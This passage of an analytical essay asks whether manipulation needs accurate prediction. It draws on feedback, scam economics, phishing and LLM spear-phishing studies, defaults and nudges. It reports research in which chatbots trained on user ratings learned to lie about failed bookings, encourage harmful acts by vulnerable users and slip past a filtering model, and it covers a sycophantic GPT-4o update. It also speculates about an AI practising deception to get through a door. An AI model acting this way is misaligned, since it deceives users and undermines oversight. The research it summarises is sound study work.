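Even the firm barriers, like NP-hardness in general, apply only to the worst cases, which may be very different from the problems a manipulator meets. Dughmi and Xu, for instance, built their hard cases for public messages from a graph-colouring puzzle. The barriers also limit only how close a method can get to the best possible result, while a manipulator may only need to do better than the people working against it. For someone trying to split a political movement, 88% of the best possible split would probably be enough.

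Bayesian persuasion also assumes that receivers have no biases and can't be fooled about the sender's rule, so it leaves out the weaknesses that manipulators usually exploit. Its hardness results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to influence people who make predictable mistakes. The model makes the sender's task easier in other ways, since it assumes the sender knows what everybody wants and believes.

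Gwern makes similar points about complexity arguments in general. Programmers often sort data with Quicksort, which is usually faster than merge sort but slower in the worst case. An adversary who can choose the data can force that worst case. Some targets can similarly make a manipulator's task harder, for example by following a rule that they must phone a supervisor before opening any door, but most people don't arrange their lives this way.

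Gwern's example of a good enough answer is a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007, programs had found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A traveller would never notice the difference, but eliminating it can take an enormous amount of computation.

It can also help to change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but its owners can put barcode tags on the floor so that it can always locate itself. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and that "all processes that are unstable we shall control." A manipulator who can't predict how a guard will answer an open question can ask one with only two possible answers, or arrive during a fire drill, when the door is already open.

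Influence without accurate prediction depends on having some control over the situation. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, which meteorologists have become much better at predicting without learning to control. People's surroundings are easier to change than the atmosphere, at least for someone who writes the form, sets the agenda or runs the website.

### Average effects

Suppose 40% of a million voters support a proposal and a message raises this to 42%. The proposal has gained 20,000 supporters, but nobody can say who they are. That would require knowing what each voter would have thought without the message, and nobody can observe the same voter both with and without it. The 20,000 is also a net gain, so the message might have won over 50,000 people and lost 30,000 others.

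Such a message is almost useless for predicting individuals. Suppose a random half of the voters receive it, and a forecaster who knows nothing else tries to predict each voter's opinion from whether they did. The message accounts for a share

$$R^2 = \frac{\tfrac14 (0.02)^2}{0.41 \times 0.59} \approx 0.0004$$

of the variation in opinions. The best predictions of children's grades in the Fragile Families Challenge scored about 500 times higher. The challenge's organisers could reasonably call their results poor, while a campaign would be delighted with 20,000 votes.

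The sender can measure the message's average effect in an experiment with a randomly chosen control group. If a share $p$ of people support the proposal and the true effect is $\delta$, then a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p = 0.4$, detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes about 400 people per group, an effect of 2 points takes about 9,600, and an effect of 0.2 points takes almost a million. An organisation with hundreds of millions of users can run an experiment of that size in an afternoon. Senders who can reach only a few people can neither measure a 2-point effect nor gain much from it. Fraudsters and campaigns alike need to reach many people for weak influence to be worthwhile.

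### Correction in place of foresight

A sender who repeats the experiment and keeps the better message each time can start from poor guesses and still improve. Engineers call this feedback, which means using the results of one action to adjust the next. A thermostat, for example, holds a room near 20 degrees without any information about the weather, the insulation or open windows. It only measures the temperature and turns up the heating when the room is too cold.

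Compare two heating systems that follow the same weather forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the room loses an extra half a degree every hour. The first system sticks to its schedule, so after ten hours the room is five degrees too cold. (A real room would lose heat more slowly as it cooled.) The second system also checks the temperature once an hour and makes up half of any shortfall. If $e_t$ is the shortfall at hour $t$, $d$ the unexpected loss per hour and $c$ the share of the shortfall that the system makes up, then

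$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + d.$$

The shortfall rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 degrees and levels off at $d/c$, which is one degree. The system's forecast is still wrong, but its errors no longer accumulate.

Feedback can also fail. If $c$ is greater than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the temperature swings more and more widely. A late reading can have the same effect. Most importantly, a thermostat controls only the temperature at its own sensor. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat will keep the sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold.

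### Learning from approval

When chatbot developers train a model on feedback, people approve or disapprove of its replies, and training makes the approved kind more likely. Nobody has to tell the model what people are like. If people approve of flattering or deceptive replies, the model can learn to produce them in the same way as it learns to give clear explanations.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training, and let it talk to users played by other language models, which rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the Llama model on these ratings and repeated the process.

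Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them.

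The researchers first made every user in the therapy setting reward bad advice, which is unrealistic. They then made only 2% of users do so and described them as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

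The chatbot sorted people into two groups using cues in the information it had about them, and it learned from the ratings which cues mattered. This is a kind of prediction, but it is much simpler than simulating a mind. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid workers who rate replies for AI companies. It can therefore learn only the tricks that work on those workers on average.

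Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to block the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

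The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers argue only that a small minority of real users might do the same. They also did not find that the chatbots learned long campaigns of manipulation. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable, and the harm was not much greater than with one or two turns.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but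 it could not say how much each change had contributed.

The same kind of approval influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

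Nobody has shown that the updated model was trying to manipulate anyone, or that it kept a detailed profile of each user. The ratings measured whether people liked a reply, and training improved those ratings at the expense of qualities they didn't measure.

People can also become attached to a model they like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned to get GPT-4o back, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. The campaign is better evidence of attachment than of a taste for flattery, because users were not asking for the withdrawn update. It shows that users who like a system may press its developer to keep it running, even if the system did not plan for this.

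Experiments suggest that people prefer flattering chatbots and that the flattery affects them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one where people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

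Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable one and thought it was unbiased. Both teams measured attitudes and intentions soon after the conversations, so it is unclear how long the effects last or how much they change what people do. Even if the effects are brief, a developer who rewards whatever users rate highly will tend to get a chatbot that confirms users' opinions.

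### What feedback requires

Feedback can replace prediction only if the learner gets many trials, because one success may be luck. By the rule of thumb above, finding an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A chatbot company gets many trials every day, while someone trying to influence a head of state may get only one.

The learner also needs a result that it can measure, preferably soon. Clicks, payments and ratings arrive within minutes. It is much harder to find out whether a conversation made someone more loyal over five years, because many other things will have affected their loyalty by then. A learner that uses a quick substitute will get better at producing the substitute, as OpenAI did with approval.

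Influence without accurate prediction also depends on failures having few consequences for the influencer. The fraudster with 100,000 addresses can succeed even if almost everyone ignores the message. But a system that has to stay hidden risks exposure with each failure. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading someone to raise the alarm, the chance of getting through 50 failures unnoticed is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Trial and error is a poor way for such a system to learn, so it needs to know more before it starts.

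An AI system that needs a particular guard to open a door can't practise on him, but it may be able to practise on receptionists at other companies, where a refusal matters little, and then try the story that worked most often. How much this helps depends on how similarly receptionists and guards react to the same story.

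## How do con artists and social engineers succeed while knowing little about their targets?

Con artists rely on strangers reacting in similar ways. Someone about to trick a barman usually knows only that he works behind a bar, handles cash and has to be polite, all of which any customer could see. That is enough if many people in the barman's position respond to the same story in the same way, and if the con artist can walk away from the ones who don't.

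### Levers that work on most people

For the BBC series *The Real Hustle*, Paul Wilson and two colleagues researched the frauds most common in Britain, tried them on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras and then gave the money back. Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, thought that con artists understood users better than his own profession did. In *Understanding scam victims* (2009), he and Wilson drew on several hundred of these scams to work out what the victims' behaviour had in common. Their 2011 version lists seven principles: distraction, social compliance, the herd, dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time.

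Distraction works because people concentrate on what they want. Applicants at a fake recruitment agency took such care over their forms that they gave away their bank details without wondering whether the agency existed. Social compliance is the habit of obeying people who seem to have authority. Wilson once posed as a police officer and ordered a man to stay in his chair, and the man sat there for over 20 minutes after Wilson drove away with his money. Stajano and Wilson explain that strangers find it hard to make someone do what they want, but much easier to trigger behaviour the person is already used to.

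Under the herd principle, people relax when others appear to be taking the same risk. Victims who have agreed to something shady can't easily complain to the police, so their dishonesty gives the con artist a hold over them. Con artists also exploit people's wish to help, as in Stajano's example, reported by Lifehacker, of the begging emails that follow natural disasters. The need and greed principle is that they can exploit whatever the victim badly wants. Time pressure makes people rely on quick rules of thumb instead of careful thought.

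Con artists and social engineers don't need to know much about the individual. A con artist does have to know what the victim wants, but money, work and affection are safe guesses.

In three-card monte, a street game in which a player bets on which of three cards is the queen, the dealer doesn't have to predict the player's choice. If the player picks a losing card, the dealer takes the bet. If he picks the queen, an accomplice in the crowd bets more and the dealer accepts that bet instead. Wilson had watched many such gangs at work, and he and Stajano conclude that real players never win. Even people who know how the dealer switches the cards lose, because they think they are playing a real game.

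The psychologist Robert Cialdini arrived at a similar list by studying salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. His six principles are reciprocity (people return favours), consistency (they stick to what they have said or done), social proof (they copy others), authority, liking (they agree more readily with people they like) and scarcity (they want what may soon run out). Both honest sellers and writers of fraudulent emails use all six.

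These lists are limited as evidence because they started from methods that people were already using, and their principles are broad enough to fit almost any success after the fact. They describe what a manipulator might try, but not how likely it is to work.

### A description that fits everyone

A manipulator may also seem to know much more about the target than he actually does. Bertram Forer demonstrated this in a classroom experiment described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual report on the results. All the reports contained the same text, which Forer had taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book.

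The students rated how well the report described them on a scale from 0 to 5. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of university lecture slides, gives their average rating as 4.3 and the average in repetitions from the 1970s and 1980s as 4.2. One of the statements was that the reader is sometimes sociable and at other times reserved.

Forer warned psychologists not to judge a personality test by whether people recognise themselves in the results. He compared statements that apply to everyone to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help tell one from another. Such statements are still useful to a fortune teller, because a client who feels understood may trust the next thing she hears, even though the fortune teller has learned nothing about her.

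Forer's study doesn't show how far that trust goes, since he measured only agreement with a flattering and rather vague text. His students also had good reason to believe it, because they had just taken a test and their teacher gave them the report.

### Letting the victims select themselves

Even a good manipulation technique fails on most people, and a con artist who spends time on all of them will go broke. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) used this problem to explain why scammers who send emails promising a share of a hidden African fortune don't make up a more believable story. Most readers find the story ridiculous, and many have heard of the "Nigerian scam".

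Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Suppose a share $d$ of the people who reply are viable, meaning that they will eventually pay. The scammer makes a net gain $G$ from each viable person and loses the cost $C$ of the correspondence on everyone else. Engaging everybody who replies is profitable only if $dG > (1-d)C$, or

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

To take invented figures, if a correspondence costs 20 dollars of the scammer's time and a success brings in 2,000 dollars, the net gain is 1,980 dollars and the threshold is 20/2,000, or 1%. If only one person in 10,000 is viable, the scammer spends 200,000 dollars on correspondence for every 2,000 dollars of income. To make a profit, he needs a story that viable people are at least 100 times as likely to answer as anyone else.

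An absurd story can screen out most of the people who would reply but never pay. Suppose a plausible email would draw 100,000 replies, ten of them from people who would pay. An absurd email puts off two of those ten but also 99.8% of the others, which leaves 208 replies. The table shows the scammer's profit in dollars at three costs per reply, again with invented figures.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
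|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100,000 | 208 |
| Viable people among them | 10 | 8 |
| Income | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Profit at 20 dollars per reply | −1,980,000 | 11,840 |
| Profit at 10 cents per reply | 10,000 | 15,979 |
| Profit at 1 cent per reply | 19,000 | 15,998 |

The scammer doesn't need to work out who is gullible, because sceptics delete the email. Herley says that the scammer's story "gets the most promising marks to self-select".

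If software cuts the cost of a correspondence to 10 cents, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.005%, or one person in 20,000, and engaging everyone becomes profitable. In this example, the absurd story still earns more at that price, because it saves nearly 10,000 dollars of correspondence and loses only 4,000 dollars of income. The plausible story earns more once the cost falls below about 4 cents. Cheaper correspondence could therefore make scams more believable as well as more common.

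Herley's model also lends some support to premise 2, that reliable manipulation requires prediction. When an attempt is expensive, the attacker must tell good prospects from bad ones, which gets much harder as victims become rarer. Herley calculates that if viable people become ten times rarer, the number a profit-seeking attacker reaches can fall a thousandfold. In one example, a scoring rule ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If even the most promising 1% of the population isn't worth attacking as a group, an attacker using this rule should go after only about 5% of viable people. The attacker would need experience with many victims to improve the rule, but can't find them without a better rule.

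The model doesn't show that scammers tell absurd stories on purpose. They may just copy stories that made money for others. There is better evidence that organised fraudsters filter their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which a supposed friend or lover spends weeks building trust and then recommends a fake investment. Most were trafficking survivors whose captors had forced them to write the messages.

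One survivor described having to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, and operators dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. These scammers come to know their victims quite well by asking them questions, but only after sending the first message to a great many strangers.

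### One success among many targets

A burglar who wants to get into a building needs only one unlocked window. The same is true of someone who wants a password that any of a company's employees could supply. If each of $n$ employees falls for a trick with probability $p$, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a success rate of 2% and 200 employees, $P = 1 - 0.98^{200}$, which is about 98%.

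The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether recipients respond independently. Suppose that half the time the staff have just had a warning and nobody falls for the trick, while the other half of the time 4% do. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success on a random day is only about 50%. An alert during the attack has a similar effect. If the twentieth recipient reports the message and the company deletes it from everyone else's inbox before they read it, the attacker gets only 20 chances instead of 200, and the probability of at least one success falls to 33%.

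Shared training, shared software and office gossip make employees more likely to respond to an attack in the same way. This can help the attacker, for instance when a whole department is expecting a message about a new payroll system. If the staff have just been warned, the attacker can often try again in a month.

The formula is no help to an attacker who needs the finance director's password in particular.

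### What phishing tests measure

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords, install harmful software or send money. Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations, so phishing is one of the few kinds of fraud where researchers can count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In 2023 its security team sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The staff knew that tests took place but not when.

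The least effective email, about an Outlook password, got 1.8% of its recipients to click on the link, while one about a change to the holiday policy got 30.8%. To write the holiday email, the senders needed to know only that the recipients worked there and cared about their holidays. Even the Outlook email got about 90 of 4,931 people to click. At that rate, an attacker who wrote to 200 employees would have a 97% or 98% chance of at least one click, assuming each employee decided independently.

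In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once. The published figures imply an average of roughly one click per employee over the whole period. If everyone had been equally likely to click, a little over 60% would have clicked at least once. The actual share was close to that, so the clicks were probably spread widely rather than coming mainly from a careless few. Only 3.5% of employees clicked four times or more, though one person fell for every email.

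Training made little difference. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked on a bad link, or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

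These click rates don't measure how often real attacks succeed. The hospital had set its filters to let the test emails through, and a click is only the first step towards a stolen password. Even if an attacker has the password, a second check at login can stop them. The study is better evidence that an email's wording affects clicks much more than training does. The choice of email changed the click rate by up to 29 percentage points.

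### Calls to the help desk

Some attackers telephone instead. Help desk staff routinely let people back into locked accounts, so a caller who claims to be locked out is making an ordinary request. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) mentions the $100 million breach of the casino company MGM as a cyberattack that involved social engineering. According to press reports, the intruders phoned MGM's help desk in September 2023 and posed as an employee whose details they had found on LinkedIn.

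Clorox, the American bleach maker, suffered a similar attack a month earlier. In 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, alleging that staff had given a caller new login details without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its cybersecurity.

In these cases the callers apparently knew something about the organisation and the person they were impersonating, but they did not need to know anything about whoever picked up the phone. Stajano and Wilson retell a similar story from the former hacker Kevin Mitnick. In it, he posed as a law enforcement officer and persuaded a state police clerk to look up confidential records in a national crime database. He seemed credible because he used the right jargon, procedures and phone numbers. Mitnick thought police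 and soldiers were especially easy targets because their training teaches them not to question a higher rank.

Staff can defend against impersonators without becoming better judges of character. If they must hang up and call the real employee on the number in the company's records, a caller with a convincing voice will achieve little, provided that staff follow the rule even when the caller sounds senior and upset.

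### Fraud by language model

A language model can write a deceptive email for a few cents. Fred Heiding's team tested how well such emails work and published the final version of the study as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who expected to receive "targeted marketing emails", and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

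In one experiment, 12% of the control group clicked on the link in an adapted spam email, while 54% of a second group clicked on the link in an email from human experts. For a third group, an automated system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for each person and mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a personal email. The click rate was also 54%. When a human checked and corrected the system's work, the rate was 56%.

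The experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project, broad enough to suit all 25 recipients, and personalized it only by adding each person's name. In this experiment, knowing that someone belonged to a university was as useful to the sender as having a profile of their latest projects and colleagues. But the groups were too small to be sure of this. With 14 clicks from 26 people, the true click rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The participants had also signed up for a study that involved emails, so they were probably more willing to click than someone working through a full inbox.

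Language models seem to have caught up with the experts quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment from Heiding's group, 30–44% of recipients clicked on links in GPT-4's emails, compared with 69–79% for emails written according to experts' rules. The click rate for experts' emails was lower in the later experiment, so the participants or emails must have differed, and only comparisons within each experiment are very informative.

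*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, on 7,741 employees of a German university. The university had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming. Small open-weight models wrote personalized emails to employees who had information about them online, for about 3 cents each, and about 10% of the recipients clicked. Two generic emails, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, had click rates of 4.1% and 3.7%.

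That comparison overstates the advantage of the personal emails, because most people who got a generic email had no public profile, and people with public profiles clicked more often on generic emails too. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with profiles, which allows a fairer comparison. Among employees with a moderate amount of information online, 12.1% clicked on the personal emails, while 7.2% and 6.1% clicked on the generic ones. Among those with the most information, 6.3% clicked on the personal emails, while 5.6% and 5.3% clicked on the generic ones. Each group that got generic emails had only about 100 people, so the gaps are uncertain.

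The best results came from a senior researcher who had five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write an email. Of the 99 people who received these emails, 24 clicked. Seven minutes is far too little time to model someone's mind, but it adds up to nearly 12 hours for 100 people. The AI models tested did much worse than the researcher, but they are also much weaker than today's best models.

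Personal details can backfire if they are wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using four different amounts of information about their jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. With each additional level of detail, the odds that they said they would open the link rose by 28%, enough to turn a 20% chance into 24%. But people became suspicious when a project was described slightly wrongly or a request would normally have arrived some other way. A sender who says less has fewer chances to make such mistakes.

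Email tests measure a single click, but many of the costliest frauds take weeks. Gressel and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could build trust over a longer period. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was software built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The software persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

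The volunteers also gave the software higher scores for trust, and most sent it 70–80% of all their messages. One of them called it "a very good listener". The software had a made-up life story and an agenda for each day. Its memory of what the volunteer had said consisted of summaries of earlier conversations and the 20 most recent messages, and it had no separate model to forecast what the volunteer would do. It sent short texts with occasional typos and waited a few minutes before answering. Its advantage seems to have been constant attentiveness, which is tiring for a person with other work to do.

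The experiment has serious limits. Ten of the 32 participants dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so some of the gap may come from the apps. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and a professional scammer might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

The insiders' accounts suggest that scripted methods may stop working when scammers try to extract the money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff followed scripts to find targets and gain their trust. Senior specialists then took over to extract the money, which insiders said required improvising and watching the victim's reactions closely. All 34 insiders the team interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly for translation, polishing and drafting replies. None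 described a scam that software ran from start to finish. They gave cost as the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The drop to 10 cents in the example above had therefore not yet reached these compounds when the interviews ended in 2025.

### What fraud totals leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of 16.6 billion dollars, a third more than the year before. The Federal Trade Commission recorded 12.5 billion dollars of reported fraud losses in the same year. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added. Francia and colleagues note that the most common complaints in the FBI's reports are about phishing and related impersonation, while the highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone such as an executive or a supplier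 to obtain a payment.

The real losses are probably higher, because some victims are too ashamed to report the crime and others have done something they would rather not explain to the police. Stajano and Wilson describe con artists who deliberately take too little to be worth reporting, or who have an accomplice pose as a fellow victim and argue against going to the police.

These totals also don't measure how often fraud works, because people don't file complaints about emails they delete. The same billions could come from a method that fools one person in ten or one in a million. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation by Christian Konradt and co-workers, which suggested that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people very willing to take risks would try it.

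Accounts of individual scams have the same gap. When *The Real Hustle* filmed its fake recruitment agency, one woman, who worked with the London police helping victims of fraud, refused to write down anything that could be used against her. The producer cut her from the programme, despite Wilson's protests.

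## How much do advertisers and interface designers gain from known biases?

Advertisers, web designers and governments can count the people who ignored them, which the police cannot do. Many of them also choose at random who sees which message or form, so their trials can measure how much someone gains by deliberately using a bias. The results range from no detectable gain to tens of percentage points.

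### Defaults

A default is the option that people get if they do nothing. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an example in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up themselves. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of this kind, covering 73,675 people. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

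Imagine a new employee whose contract arrives with the pension box already ticked. She may sign without noticing the box. If she notices it, she has to work out whether the plan suits her before she can sensibly untick it, and she can put that off for years. She may also take the tick as advice from an employer who knows more about pensions than she does. Once she thinks of the pension as hers, giving it up feels like a loss. Whoever ticked the box doesn't need to know which of these reasons will keep her from unticking it.

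Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how much each default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the existing state of affairs, and how much effort it took to switch. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. The effort of switching made no clear difference, but it hardly varied between the experiments. Governments sometimes change how much effort is required. Chile used to let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

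Defaults don't always work. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. One reason may be that people see a default as a recommendation, and discount it if they distrust whoever set it.

The effect of a default also depends on what people would choose without one. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate their organs when donating was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. Compared with no default, the default in favour of donation raised agreement by only three percentage points, while the default against it lowered agreement by 37.

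A default can also change what a form records without changing much else. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a book chapter by the designer Harry Brignull, reports that consent rates for organ donation were 4% to 28% in European countries where people had to sign up, and 86% to almost 100% in those that presumed consent. But the economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, and the family can't tell from presumed consent what their relative wanted.

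### Deceptive designs

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, are interfaces that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested some on about 2,000 Americans who had just answered a survey about privacy. Participants were offered a data protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. The plain version of the offer had one button to accept and one to decline. In the mild version, the only alternative to accepting was a button for "other options", and people who pressed it had to state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people could not skip for several seconds, followed by a confusingly worded question.

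In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reported acceptance rates of 11% for the plain version, 26% for the mild one and 42% for the aggressive one. If people who abandoned the experiment count as refusing, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that roughly one in eight people abandoned the aggressive version. That version also made people angry, which the mild one mostly did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers might prefer the mild one.

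Their second experiment compared individual tricks. Hiding the price in small print, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse worked well. Telling people they had to act now did not, although Stajano and Wilson list time pressure among con artists' methods and Cialdini lists scarcity among his principles of persuasion. The researchers told everyone the truth at the end and nobody received a bill, so the experiments don't show how many people would have cancelled after the first charge.

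Field trials on cookie banners found a similar pattern. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly varied the banners they saw on ordinary websites. Hiding the alternatives behind one more click was more effective than changing only the banner's appearance. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banners used no tricks. In a trial with over 70,000 participants by Chile's consumer agency, also described in Brignull's chapter, making refusal the default raised the share who rejected cookies by 86 percentage points. Such a large effect from a default suggests that few people care much about cookies.

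Companies have made a great deal of money from known biases. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

### The shrinking average

Defaults are one kind of nudge. Others include reminders, clearer labels and messages about what most people do. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges and reported an average effect of $d = 0.43$. The statistic $d$ expresses a difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread within them:

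$$d = \frac{\text{mean with the nudge} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

By a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, a $d$ of 0.43 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 71%, while a $d$ of 0.04 would raise it to 52%.

Published results can exaggerate effects even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a nudge has a true $d$ of 0.1 and 100 teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. With groups this small, a result is statistically significant only if the measured $d$ is above about 0.39. Chance will push about seven teams' results past that threshold. If journals publish only those seven papers, readers will see an effect at least four times too large.

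In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected Mertens's data for this bias by averaging over many statistical models. Some of the models estimate how much less likely disappointing results are to be published, and others estimate how effects shrink as studies become more precise. The table gives $d$ before and after the correction, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

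| Type of nudge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The title is easy to misread, because Maier's team was undecided about whether the average nudge has an effect. They calculated that the data were about equally likely either way. For information nudges, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults.

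*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, which has the same problem on a larger scale. The synthesis covers 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average $d$ is 0.27, or 0.29 after one kind of correction for publication bias. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduces it to 0.004, though corrections of this sort can go too far.

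Complete trial records are better evidence than published trials alone because they include results that might never have been published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for government agencies. In 126 trials on over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points. The typical group in a journal trial had 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in a nudge-unit trial, so the journal trials could reliably detect only large effects. The published version of *RCTs to Scale* attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

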